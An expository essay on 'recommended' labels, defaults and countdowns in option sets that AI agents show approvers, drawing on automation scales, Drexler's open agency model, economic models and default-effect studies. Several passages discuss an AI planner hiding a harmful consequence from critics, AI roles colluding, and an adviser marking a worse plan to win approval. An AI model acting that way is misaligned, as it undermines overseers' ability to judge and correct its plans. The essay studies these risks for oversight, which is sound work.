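# Recommended-option labels and defaults in choices presented by AI

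## What it means to mark one option among several

AI systems that plan work for people often offer several plans and mark the one they favour. The mark may be the word "recommended", a place at the top of the list, a pre-ticked box, or a timer that starts the favoured plan if nobody replies. Psychologists, economists and designers studied such marks on forms, menus and shop pages long before language models could write plans. Their work is relevant to AI oversight because it bears on whether a person who picks the marked plan has chosen it or only approved it.

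Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out work in many steps, to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent inspects the system and proposes three plans. The replication plan is to copy the records while the old database keeps running, keep the two in sync for two weeks, and then switch over with a few minutes of interruption. The weekend plan is to shut the service down for a night, copy everything and restart. The piecemeal plan is to move one department at a time over two months. The agent lists the replication plan first and adds "(Recommended)" after its name.

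Existing products work much like this. The developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, mentions an agent that needs to ask which database a new project should use, and it limits each such question to two to four options. A third party posted a copy of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as *source dump of claude code*. It contains an instruction to put a recommended option first and tag it as such.

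### The terms

The three plans form an *option set*, the alternatives that a presenter shows a person to choose from. The system that writes the plans is the *plan generator*, and the person who picks or approves one before anybody carries it out is the *approver*, here a manager. An option set alone does not determine what happens if the approver doesn't reply. In Anthropic's developer kit, the agent stays paused until it gets an answer, however long that takes, so a manager who goes home without replying will find the old database still running on Monday. The guide also suggests that developers add an "Other" field, where the manager can type an answer that isn't among the agent's plans.

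A *default* is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. In the migration, the weekend plan is the default if, for instance, the company has told the agent to move the database on Saturday unless the manager picks another option.

A *preselection* is an option already ticked or highlighted, which one confirming action accepts. The replication plan would appear with its circle filled in, and the manager would only have to press Enter. If she does nothing, the dialog stays open and nothing happens. A preselection acts more like a default on a long form, where a person who fills in the other fields and presses "submit" also accepts every ticked box she never looked at.

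A *recommended label* shows which option the presenter prefers, with nothing selected in advance. In the scene above, the agent labels the replication plan but waits for the manager to choose, and picking that plan takes as many keystrokes as picking either of the others. Because the dialog has no default and the manager must pick something for the work to continue, this is an *active choice* even with the label. The plan's position at the top is a separate cue, since she would still read it first without the label. An agent that follows the instruction to both label an option and list it first therefore gives that option two advantages.

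A *badge* is a recommended label that a shopping or booking platform attaches to a product, such as a "top pick" sign beside one hotel in a list. If the shopper does nothing, she books no room. The platform often earns money from the sale, so it has an interest in where the badge goes, which the migration agent may not have.

Under a *countdown default*, the system proceeds if the person does not respond within a set time. According to *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026), an article from the Japanese IT company Classmethod, Claude Code's question dialogs used to continue by themselves when the user was idle, but from version 2.1.200 they wait unless the user turns a timeout on. A companion Classmethod article, *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout) for waiting for Claude Code*, gives sixty seconds, five minutes and ten minutes as example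 settings.

The effect of a countdown depends on which option the system takes when time runs out. The article on the update reports that Claude Code takes whatever the user has selected at that moment, or nothing if the user has selected nothing, and expressly not the option tagged as recommended. The companion article describes the option taken as the one "pre-selected at that point". The two accounts agree if the dialog opens with no option highlighted. If it opens with the top option highlighted, and that option is the recommended one, the system takes the recommended option even if the user has selected nothing. List order, highlighting and a timer can thus together make the label work as a default, even though nobody designed it as one.

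Researchers attribute much of the influence of these marks to two tendencies. *Status quo bias* is the tendency to stay with the current or preset option more often than its merits explain. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Status quo bias requires something already in place, such as a preselected plan, or the old database when one of the options is to leave it where it is. A bare label on one of three new plans therefore triggers little status quo bias, but it may trigger automation bias in full because a machine wrote it. Findings about preselected boxes thus do not carry over to recommended labels without further evidence.

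### From offering options to asking for approval

Engineers had terms for dividing decisions between people and machines well before AI agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater machines, described ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts on its own. The levels relevant to marked options are in the lower and middle part of the scale. They appear below in the short wording that later writers usually give, with the migration as the example.

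| What the computer does | In the migration | If the manager does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Offers all the alternatives | The agent lists every workable way of moving the records | Nothing moves |
| Narrows them to a few | The agent presents three plans | Nothing moves |
| Suggests one | The agent puts forward the replication plan | Nothing moves |
| Carries out one if the human approves | The agent has the replication plan ready and asks for a yes | Nothing moves |
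| Allows the human a limited time to veto | The agent will start at six o'clock unless the manager stops it | The agent moves the records |

Silence counts as consent only in the last row, which includes countdown defaults. In the four rows above it, the manager has to act, but her part in the decision shrinks from row to row. She compares every method when she gets a full list, but only the ones the agent selected when she gets three plans. When the agent asks for a yes, she judges only whether a single plan is good enough.

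Anthropic's developer kit separates narrowing the options from approving an action, and the difference is visible in the code. Claude pauses either to ask a clarifying question with several options or to request permission for one particular action, such as deleting a file. In the sample program for permission requests in the kit's guide, the letter y counts as approval and any other input counts as refusal.

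A recommended label makes it less clear whether an AI agent is offering a few options or asking for approval of one. An agent that shows three plans and labels one as recommended has formally only narrowed the field, but it has also suggested a plan. The question is whether people treat this as a choice among three plans or as a request to approve the labeled one.

A manager who dislikes the tagged replication plan can still see the other plans and their descriptions, and can choose one with a keystroke. If the agent had proposed only one plan, she would have to ask for another. The tag also gives her information, since the agent has inspected the database and she may not have. But if she reads only the tagged plan, finds nothing wrong with it and confirms, she has done what she would have done if the agent had shown her that plan alone. The company's log will still record a selection from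 three plans, and anyone who later relies on it as evidence of human judgement will credit her with a comparison she never made.

The scale cannot show which of these answers is right. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a position paper by the engineer David Kaber, question whether levels of automation predict much and doubt that the scales are useful for designing highly automated systems. They regard a level as an abstraction, which seems right for a labelled option set. The scale provides names for the levels the set might occupy, but only observing what people do with the set can show which level it occupies in use.

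Later work separates things that the single scale combines. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload (1999)*, an experiment with a control task, treats generating options and selecting among them as separate jobs, each of which a designer may automate or leave to a person. In the migration, the agent generates all the options and the manager selects one. The tag is the agent's first contribution to the selection. Ben Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, goes further and separates the level of automation from the level of human control, aiming for high levels of both. His scheme suits AI planners well, because an agent may draft every plan and copy every record while the manager keeps the decision. The tag does not change how much work the agent does, so the only question is how much control she retains.

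### Why some safety designs want people to choose among plans

Whether she retains it matters to AI safety proposals that rely on human selection as a safeguard. Eric Drexler, writing from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, contrasts two pictures of advanced AI. In one, a single agent holds a goal, plans internally and acts, and people confront a possibly deceptive system whose plan they may be unable to read. His alternative, the *open agency model*, divides these functions among separate roles. Generative models are prompted with the goal and write diverse plans, most of which go unused. Independent critics compare and evaluate the plans. Task-bound agents then carry out the selected plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while other systems monitor the results. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) assigns the choice itself to humans, with AI advisers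 that compete to point out problems.

The safety gain comes from requiring a written plan before anyone acts, so that a bad plan can be discarded. Drexler considers a poor explanation reason enough to reject a plan. In a forum comment, Drexler adds that people need to be able to interpret the proposals and have less need to understand the process that produced them. On this view, the manager can do her job without knowing how a neural network works, as long as she can read the replication plan. One large model could fill any or all of the roles. Drexler thinks everyday tasks already follow this pattern, as in travel planning, where a system proposes trips, advises on them and makes the reservations.

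Drexler uses elementary game theory to answer the objection that clever AI systems in different roles would collude against the person they serve. He argues that collusion is easy among a few similar systems that communicate freely and interact repeatedly, but fragile among many diverse systems with restricted communication, where a single critic that refuses to cooperate can expose the scheme. He adds that developers have ordinary reasons to build the second kind of arrangement, because several competing proposers and critics also produce better answers.

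The migration agent meets few of these conditions. The same model wrote all three plans and marked one of them "(Recommended)". Drexler's design allows plenty of advice about which plan is best, but that advice comes from independent evaluators, whereas the tag is the model's assessment of its own work.

His argument is structural, and he offers no experiments on how people choose. He also assumes that critics or people will notice a serious fault. A planner capable enough to hide a harmful consequence from all of them would get its plan through. And if approvers simply take the tagged plan, human approval filters out very little, even when the faults are obvious.

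### When a choice is real

The same test therefore applies to a safety design, a hospital order form and a shopping page. A choice is real to the extent that what the person picks depends on the content of the options and not on which one is marked.

Suppose that in the migration example the tag moves from the replication plan to the weekend plan and nothing else changes. If the manager's pick moves with it, the tag caused the switch. The *label effect* is the difference in how often people choose the same option when it is marked and when it is not. Now suppose the tag is back on the replication plan, but the plan no longer includes the step that checks the copied records against the originals. A manager who still confirms it, and would have confirmed it with other steps missing too, is *rubber-stamping*, which means approving what the agent proposes when they would also approve something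 worse.

Real choices in this sense are not always better. A manager who knows little about databases may do well to follow an agent that has carefully examined hers, since its label may lead her to the best plan sooner than her own reading would. She has then decided to trust the agent, which may be sound, but the agent has chosen the plan. In most cases both the label and the content will matter, with the label settling the choice when two plans look about equal and the content settling it when one is plainly bad. One pick is not enough to tell how much the label influenced her, because the log looks the same whether she compared the plans or took the first. Separating the effect of the label from the effect of the content requires many picks, with the label on different options and plans of varying quality.

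## What theory predicts when an adviser marks a favourite

An unbiased manager may still change her pick whenever the tag moves. If the agent knows something about the plans that she doesn't, its tag is evidence, and she can reasonably act on it. Economists have modelled how far such a person should follow an adviser, which gives a baseline for judging how people actually behave.

### A chooser without bias

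Suppose each of the three migration plans is equally likely to be the best. The agent marks the best plan 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time. The manager first reads the plans without looking at the tag. On her own, she picks the best plan 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. She knows all these figures, and her mistakes are independent of the agent's.

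One day the agent marks the replication plan while she favours the weekend plan. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, her revision depends on how likely this disagreement would be under each possibility.

| If the best plan is | Agent marks replication | Manager picks weekend | Product | Probability that this plan is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.538 |
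| Weekend | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.346 |
| Piecemeal | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.115 |

The last column shows each product divided by their sum, 0.26. The marked plan is best with probability 0.54 and her own pick with probability 0.35, so she should give up her pick. Her pick differs from the marked plan in 52% of cases, and the same calculation applies each time. An unbiased manager therefore always approves the marked plan, which raises her accuracy from 60% to 70%. The same reasoning applies to defaults that people read as advice, which is one explanation for why defaults work.

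When she is the better judge, she should overrule the agent whenever they differ. If *h* is her accuracy, the marked plan is more likely than her own pick to be best only if 0.7 × (1 − *h*) is larger than 0.3 × *h*, which means *h* is below 0.7. At 80% accuracy, when the two differ, her own pick is best with probability 0.59 and the marked plan with 0.34.

Most people's accuracy varies from case to case. Suppose the manager recognises the situation in half of the migrations and is right in 80% of those, but is right in only 40% of the rest. Her average is still 60%. If she can tell the two halves apart, she should trust herself in the familiar cases and the tag in the others. She then picks the best plan 75% of the time, more often than either she or the agent alone, and she still picks the marked plan in about 80% of cases.

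A high agreement rate therefore doesn't prove that she is rubber-stamping, because that depends on what she would do with a worse proposal. Suppose one marked plan in fifty has a fault she cannot miss, such as no backup, and she rejects those and accepts the rest. She would agree 98% of the time, while a colleague who presses Enter without reading would agree 100% of the time. Over twenty decisions, their logs would be identical about two times out of three.

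Bias would shift the 70% threshold. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), the recommended action becomes a reference point, and the decision-maker gives more weight to losses from departing from it than to equal gains. In the migration example, the manager should overrule the agent once her own accuracy exceeds 70%. If losses count twice as much as gains, she does so only above about 82%, and between those two figures she follows a tag that is less reliable than she is. Detecting this from an agreement rate requires knowing how accurate both of them are.

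### Who decides when the approver knows less

The example takes the manager's 60% as given, but how much she knows depends partly on her effort. Aghion and Tirole (1997) model that effort in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss can have formal authority while a subordinate has real authority.

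In the model, a principal and an agent face several projects that look alike at first. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. Both probabilities rise with costly effort. Her favourite project yields her a profit *B*. The agent's favourite yields her α*B* on average, where α, a number above zero and at most one, measures how far their interests coincide. If she is informed, she picks her favourite. If only the agent is informed, she approves its proposal, because choosing blindly could land her with a project that does serious damage. Before the cost of effort, she can expect

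*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B*.

Suppose the principal is informed with probability *E* = 0.3, the agent is informed with probability *e* = 0.9 and, in the simplest version of the model, both prefer the same project with probability α = 0.8. The principal decides from her own knowledge in 30% of cases, and the agent in effect decides in 63%. In the remaining 7%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. She overrules the agent only when both are informed and prefer different projects, which is 5.4% of cases. She approves 94% of the proposals she receives, but only about a quarter of those approvals rest on her own knowledge.

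Aghion and Tirole call the uninformed principal's approval optimal rubber-stamping. She would also approve a project that served her worse, but approving can still be sensible when she knows little. They list how often a boss overrules subordinates as one measure of real authority, but add that the count needs correcting because subordinates hold back projects they know she will reject.

The principal investigates until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − α*e*) × *B*, so she checks less when the agent is more trustworthy or more diligent. Supervising more agents raises the cost of checking each one, which also leads her to check less. The shorter the useful life of a project, the sooner she stops investigating, and if α is high enough she approves without looking. A manager with ten AI agents and a countdown on each faces both the higher cost of checking and the time pressure.

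In Aghion and Tirole's model, checking has a second drawback, because an agent that expects the boss to overrule it puts in less effort. Some neglect therefore helps the boss, and they find that the best organisation always overloads her. An AI agent that works equally hard however often people overrule it would remove that benefit. The model also includes one way for an uninformed boss to use her formal authority. If some project would cause her a loss, and the agent can produce evidence that she can verify, she can refuse to approve anything until the evidence rules that project out. For the migration, that evidence could come from a rehearsal on a copy of the database.

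### Why an adviser may mark the better-looking plan

An adviser can rank the plans as the manager does and still mark the wrong one as recommended. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) shows how this happens when the adviser wants some plan to go ahead and the manager may reject them all. Here is the paper's numerical example, applied to the migration.

The replication plan is worth either 1 or 7 to the company, and the weekend plan either 4 or 6. All four combinations are equally likely, and only the agent knows which is true. Keeping the old database is worth 5.2 to the manager and nothing to the agent. If a plan goes ahead, the manager and the agent each get what it is worth.

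Suppose first that the agent always marks the better plan. It then marks replication only when replication is worth 7, and the manager approves it because 7 is more than 5.2. It marks the weekend plan whenever replication is worth 1. The weekend plan is then worth either 4 or 6, which averages 5. That is less than 5.2, so she rejects it, even though it has the higher average before any advice, 5 against 4. Che and colleagues call the replication plan "conditionally better-looking" because a recommendation raises her opinion of it more.

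This honest arrangement can't last. When replication is worth 1 and the weekend plan 6, the agent gets 1 by marking replication and zero by marking the weekend plan, because the manager rejects that plan. The agent would therefore mark replication every time, so the tag would carry no information and the manager would keep the old database.

The agent's tag still gives the manager some information, but it is distorted. The manager always approves replication when it is marked, and approves a marked weekend plan one time in four. If the weekend plan is worth 6, marking it gives the agent 1.5 on average, more than the 1 it would get from a poor replication plan, so it marks honestly. If the weekend plan is worth 4, both tags give the agent 1, and in equilibrium it marks replication in a third of these cases. Because the agent marks fewer of the weekend plans worth 4, a marked weekend plan is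 worth 5.2 on average, so the manager is willing to approve it sometimes.

When the agent marks a replication plan worth 1 over a weekend plan worth 4, she approves it, though she and the agent would both have done better with the weekend plan. This distortion lowers her average to 5.75, from the 6 she would get if the agent always marked the better plan and she always approved it. As the value of the status quo, the old database, rises from 5 to 5.5, the agent marks the wrong plan more often and her average falls to 5.5. If the old database is worth more than 5.5, she rejects everything.

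Che and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker whose adviser panders does better by handing over the choice, which yields 6 in this example. She can do slightly better than that by committing in advance to always approve replication and to approve the weekend plan one time in four. The agent then marks honestly, and her average is about 6.1. Both remedies require her to give up some freedom to reject a plan after hearing the advice, which conflicts with safety designs that rely on people keeping that freedom. Handing over the choice also looks less attractive if the adviser has favourites among the plans, as a platform does when sellers pay for badges.

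Marking one plan out of several can also win approval for a plan the manager would reasonably refuse on its own. Suppose two plans are each equally likely to be worth 2 or 6, and the old database is worth 4.5. The manager refuses a single plan, which is worth 4 on average. If she is offered both with an honest tag on the better one, she can expect 5 and accepts, because she learns from the tag that the plan is at least as good as the other. But if the second plan is filler that could never have been the better one, the tagged plan is still worth only 4 on average, and a manager who thinks the comparison was real approves it by mistake.

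### Advice, attention and the length of the list

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study how advice affects checking. In their model, a person receives advice of known reliability, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. They judge the result by the quality of the final decision and leave out the effort of checking, because an organisation often sees only the decision.

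In their model, advice never lowers average decision quality when there are only two possible states of the world, but it can when there are three. Their example is a decision to treat a patient who may be at low risk, severely ill, or unsuited to the treatment. Without advice, the decision-maker pays for diagnostic information. Advice can shift her beliefs so far that she no longer does, even though the information would have mattered for her decision. Whenever such harmful advice exists, advice can also be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them.

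Chen and colleagues prove that advice does no harm on average in problems like the migration example, where only one plan is right and all right answers are worth the same. Their result depends on assuming that the effort of an investigation equals the uncertainty it removes, so checking takes less effort once advice has settled part of the question. Many real checks take the same effort however much is already known.

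Suppose the right plan is worth 100 to the manager and a wrong one nothing, and that a full technical review takes time she values at 35 and always finds the best plan. Without a tag, her own reading is right 60% of the time, so a review adds 40 on average. She always orders it, always chooses the right plan and nets 65. With the tag, she and the agent agree in 48% of cases, and their shared pick is right 87.5% of the time. She skips the review in those cases because it would add only 12.5. When they disagree, a review adds 46, so she orders it. Overall, she now nets about 76 but chooses the right plan only 94% of the time. This leaves her better off, but it hurts a company that bears the cost of a failed migration and not of her time.

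The loss grows if she and the agent make the same mistakes, which is likely when she reads descriptions that the agent wrote. Suppose that when the agent marks a wrong plan, she favours the same one half the time. Her overall accuracy stays at 60% if she is right in 72% of the cases where the agent is right and 32% of the cases where it is wrong. They now agree in 65% of cases, so she skips more reviews and ends up right only 85% of the time.

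Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, ask how many options an AI assistant should show. A user describes what she wants, which takes effort, and the assistant returns a list, which takes effort to search. The search effort grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from one option to three adds as much effort as going from three to nine. A longer list helps because it covers more of what the user left unsaid. In one of their cases, with preferences along 15 dimensions, the best length is 15 options. If the assistant may show only one option, it should show exactly what she described.

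These models assume that the user finds the best item on an unlabelled list. A user who always takes the marked item effectively has a list of one. The other items still cover wishes she left unsaid, but she gains nothing from them. A more precise description of what she wants would help her more than extra options.

### A recommender that misreads the menu

In the models so far, the adviser understands which options are available. Kops and Tsakas (2026) drop that assumption in *Choice via AI*. They treat the AI as a function that interprets a menu and returns the option it ranks highest under that interpretation, which may leave out options or add some that were never there. In their example, a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and gets one from a political science journal, because the AI defines economics more broadly than she does.

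Misreading the options can do damage even when the AI ranks them as the user does. In one of their constructions, both prefer *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, but the AI reads *x* as *y*, *y* as *z* and *z* as *x*. These three options make seven possible menus. The AI recommends something off the menu in four of them and the worse of two options in a fifth. It recommends what the user would have picked in only the remaining two.

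Kops and Tsakas prove that several rankings can fit the same set of recommendations, so an AI may recommend what a manager would have chosen every time and still rank the options differently. To recover the AI's ranking, she would need to see its recommendations from many overlapping menus, and its misreadings of those menus would have to preserve exactly which menus contain which others. If she sees one set of three plans per project, she has very little evidence of its ranking.

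A plan generator writes its own list of options, so it is unlikely to recommend a plan that isn't on the list. It can still misread the request. If the manager rules out interruptions during working hours and the agent wrongly assumes those hours end at five, all three plans may break her rule, including the marked one.

### When nobody knows how reliable the adviser is

Most of these models assume that the approver knows how good her adviser is. Someone who has just installed an AI agent does not know how good it is, and other assumptions fail as well.

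| Model | What it assumes | What fails for an AI planner of unknown reliability |
|---|---|---|
| The unbiased chooser | Known accuracies, independent mistakes, all wrong plans equally bad | She has to guess the 70%; both may err together; one wrong plan may destroy data while another only wastes a weekend |
| Aghion and Tirole | She knows how far interests coincide; any project an informed agent proposes is at least harmless to her; effort depends on incentives | A proposed plan may do net harm, so blind approval may be worse than doing nothing |
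| Che and colleagues | The adviser knows what each plan is worth, shares her ranking, and cares whether she accepts | The agent may misjudge the plans, and she can't tell whether its training rewarded acceptance |
| Chen and colleagues | She knows how often each piece of advice is right and draws the correct conclusion | She can't work out how much checking the advice makes unnecessary |
| Dong and colleagues | The assistant has correct beliefs and no aims of its own; the user finds the best item | Wrong beliefs produce a list that covers the wrong options |
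| Kops and Tsakas | A fixed ranking and a fixed way of reading menus | The same request may produce different advice on different runs; known reliability is not required |

Uncertainty about reliability does not by itself change what an unbiased manager should do. If she thinks the agent is equally likely to be right 50% or 90% of the time, she should treat it as 70% reliable for a single decision and follow the tag. But if she believes it is right 70% of the time and the true figure is 50%, following the tag lowers her accuracy from the 60% she would achieve alone to 50%. Reliability may also differ by type of task. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time on routine migrations and 50% on unusual ones, and the two are equally common. Following it on both gives her 70% accuracy. If she can tell them apart, following it only on the routine ones and deciding the unusual ones herself gives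 her 75%.

She could try to learn the agent's reliability by writing down her own pick before she looks at the tag. If she is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the two should agree in 48% of cases when the agent is right 70% of the time, and in 40% when it is right half the time. Telling these two rates apart takes roughly 150 decisions, and most managers will never approve that many migrations. The method also fails if the two make the same mistakes. In the earlier case of shared errors they agreed 65% of the time, more than the 60% she would see with a perfect agent.

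## Experiments on defaults and status quo bias

An unbiased manager follows a mark only to the extent that it gives her information about the plans. Since the 1980s, experiments have measured how much more people favor an option than such information justifies when the option is already in place or takes effect if they do nothing. Most of this work concerns defaults and preselection, not labels alone.

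### Options already in place

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reported the first experimental demonstration of status quo bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students, most of them first-year MBA students, a questionnaire of decision problems. In one problem, the student inherits a fortune from a great-uncle and picks one of four investments. In the *neutral* version, the inheritance is money and all four investments are new. In the *status quo* versions, the uncle had already put much of the fortune into one of the four, and the student decides whether to leave it there or move it, with insignificant taxes and fees for moving it. Each student saw only one version of each problem. The researchers varied which investment was already in place, so they could compare how often students chose the same investment when it was the status quo, when another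 investment was, and when none was.

| Investment | Chosen when already in place | Chosen in the neutral version | Chosen when another was in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Each investment was chosen most often when it was already in place. The groups were small, between 18 and 45 students in the first column, so no single row is strong evidence. But the other problems, such as those about job offers, bids and car colours, mostly showed the same pattern. In 46 of 66 comparisons, an option was chosen most often as the status quo, less often in the neutral version, and least often when a rival was in place.

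Pooling all the problems, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two straight lines:

share when already in place = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share when another option is in place = 0.83 × neutral share

These lines would result if 17 in every 100 people kept whatever was in place and the other 83 chose as they would have anyway. The fit doesn't prove that two such groups exist, since a mild pull on everybody could produce similar averages. If a third of managers would pick each migration plan on equal terms, but the company's calendar already listed the weekend plan, the lines predict that 45% would keep it and 28% would pick each of the others. Being in place helps most with options that people would seldom choose on equal terms. An option that only 10% would pick rises to 25%, while one that 90% would pick gains two points.

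The students earned nothing for their answers, and the status quo option always came first on the list, while the order in the neutral versions varied. Some of the 17 points may therefore come from list position. The same confound arises when an AI agent both labels a plan as recommended and lists it first. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication (one whose plan was fixed in advance), repeated four of the problems with two groups of 311 and 316 Americans recruited online and found strong support for the bias in three of them.

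Status quo bias also affects numerical choices. In another problem, students acted as a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and nearby farmers. When the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet, the students gave it 153,000 on average. When he had given it 300,000, they gave it 200,000 on average. A difference of 200,000 acre-feet in the previous allocation thus changed the average answer by about 47,000, or roughly a quarter as much.

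The evidence was weaker when students created the status quo themselves. In a two-stage problem about leasing aircraft, their earlier decisions significantly constrained later ones in two versions of the task but not in two others.

### Health plans and pension funds

People may keep the same health plan for years because they still like it, so persistence alone is not evidence of bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser therefore compared new Harvard employees, who had no existing plan, with colleagues of the same age who had enrolled before 1980. Among employees aged 21 to 31, 6% of the new employees chose Blue Cross/Blue Shield, the dominant plan in 1980, while 27% of the earlier enrollees still had it. Among those aged 52 to 61, the figures were 25% and 50%. Under 4% of all staff switched plans in each of the last two years studied, about a tenth of the rate needed to bring the earlier enrollees'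 choices close to those of the new employees.

Some of this inertia was reasonable. The newer plans were mostly health maintenance organisations, and joining one could mean giving up a familiar doctor. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version that kept the free choice of doctor, 466 employees, about 5% of the total, moved to it from the standard plan within a year. They were evidently willing to switch when it meant giving up little.

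The other data set concerns university staff who divided their retirement contributions between a bond fund, TIAA, and a share fund, CREF. They could change the split for future contributions every year at no cost, yet only 28% had ever done so. About a third thought their original choice had been informed, and nearly half had divided the money equally. But new and old participants of the same age chose splits that were usually within a few percentage points of each other. Participants clearly showed inertia, but the evidence that it distorted their choices is much weaker than in the Harvard data.

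### Organ donation and pension enrolment

A default takes effect if a person gives no answer, whereas a student shown a status quo option on a questionnaire still has to answer. The two best-known studies of defaults concern decisions that many people put off.

Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors if they moved to a new state. One group was told they would be donors unless they opted out, another that they would not be donors unless they opted in, and a third had to choose with no default. According to *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021), 82% agreed to donate when donation was the default, 79% when there was no default, and 42% when the default was not to donate.

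The 40-point gap is between the two defaults. Compared with active choice, the donor default raised the share of people who agreed to donate by three points, and the non-donor default lowered it by 37. If most people would donate when they have to decide, a donor default can't raise that share much. A preselected plan may likewise have a tiny effect if the agent preselects what the manager would have picked, and a large one if it preselects something else.

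Differences between countries look even bigger. Sign-up rates for organ donation are in the high nineties, in percent, where the law presumes consent and far lower where people must opt in, according to *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019). But presumed consent counts people as donors even if they have never thought about the matter. White and colleagues also cite a later policy study in which a donor default did not increase donation.

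Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied real savings decisions in the records of a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement plan automatically and let them opt out. Participation was 86% among employees who joined under the new rule and about 50% among those who had to sign up. Many of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the company's preset contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen. The two groups joined at different times and were not randomly assigned, but the 36-point gap is too large to attribute easily to differences between them.

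### The average effect and its spread

Jachimowicz and colleagues searched for every experiment that compared opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice. Their search, which ended in May 2017, found 58 data sets from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. A meta-analysis, which pools such results statistically, gave an average effect of d = 0.68 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.83). The estimate fell to 0.63 after adjusting for data sets that came from the same study or article.

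The measure *d* expresses a difference in standard deviations, so studies of money donated and studies of yes-or-no answers can share one scale. For yes-or-no choices, the researchers used a formula in which the same *d* corresponds to a different number of percentage points depending on the starting share. A *d* of 0.68 would raise a share of 5% to 29%, 33% to 67%, and 80% to 98%. The organ donation experiment had a *d* of about 0.86 and the pension study about 0.80, both somewhat above average.

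In the 38 data sets with yes-or-no choices, people chose an option 27 percentage points more often on average when it was preset. In a popular article for Behavioral Scientist, *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, the researchers wrote that people choose the preselected option "27 percent more often", which understates the finding. If 50% of people would otherwise choose an option, a 27% increase would raise that share to about 64%, but a 27-point increase would raise it to 77%.

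Results varied very widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten were not significant and two were significantly negative. For one of the negative results, White and colleagues report that when parents were asked about vaccinating their sons against the human papillomavirus, 75% accepted if they had to opt in and 52% if vaccination was the default. About 98% of the variation between studies reflects real differences between them rather than chance in sampling.

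The published interval of 0.53 to 0.83 describes uncertainty about the average effect, not the range of effects that individual defaults have. The interval's width implies that true effects vary across studies with a standard deviation of roughly 0.58. If they follow a bell curve, about one default in eight would push people away from the preset option. The effect of adding a preselection to an approval dialog could fall anywhere in this wider spread.

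Jachimowicz and colleagues could explain only a little of the variation in default effects between studies. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and apparently worse for environmental choices, perhaps because people care less about which product they buy than about the environment. They detected no difference between laboratory and field studies, between choices with and without financial consequences, or between studies with more than a thousand people and smaller ones.

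The 27-point figure comes from comparisons of opt-out with opt-in, excluding active choice. It therefore measures the difference between opposite defaults, like the 40-point figure from the organ donation experiment. Preselecting one plan on a form that previously had no preselection should usually have a smaller effect.

### Endorsement, endowment and ease

Researchers commonly give three reasons why people stay with a default:

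- *Endorsement*: people take the default as advice from whoever set it.
- *Endowment*: people treat the default as something they already have, and judge the alternatives by what they would lose in giving it up.
- *Ease*: keeping the default takes less effort than working out what one wants and changing the setting.

Very few of the 58 studies directly measured endorsement, endowment or ease. Jachimowicz and colleagues trained two coders to rate how likely each study's design was to trigger each one. The effect of defaults was larger by 0.32 in *d* for each additional point the coders gave for endorsement, on a scale from zero to two, and by 0.31 for each point they gave for endowment. Ratings of ease made no difference (−0.05).

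These results offer modest support. The coders agreed only moderately on endorsement and ease. The positive results for endorsement and endowment only just reached statistical significance, and the endowment result was not significant under a stricter method. The null result for ease may reflect the studies themselves, most of which made opting out about equally easy. Outside the laboratory, the ease of opting out varies a great deal. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

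Direct experiments also support the endorsement explanation. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, studied defaults for organ donation and retirement saving. Participants acting as policymakers tended to choose the default that matched their own view of what others ought to do, and participants given a default inferred that view from it. Jachimowicz and colleagues point to later work in which defaults had less effect when people distrusted whoever had set them.

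The distinction affects how far these findings apply to AI agents. A preselected migration plan can involve all three causes, because it looks like the agent's advice (endorsement), feels like the plan already under way (endowment), and can be accepted by pressing Enter without reading the alternatives (ease). A label with nothing selected still conveys the advice but removes most of the endowment effect. It also removes the ease of accepting a plan by pressing Enter, although the manager can still save effort by not comparing plans.

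### How much time people take

Effort may matter more than the meta-analysis could detect. Ortmann, Ryvkin and colleagues (2021), in *Defaults with Misaligned Incentives*, tested the role of effort in a laboratory insurance market with 202 students. In each of twelve rounds, a student faced four kinds of loss, saw a small sample of the odds, and chose how many to insure against. Some students started each round with no insurance and others with full insurance, and both groups could change this with a few clicks.

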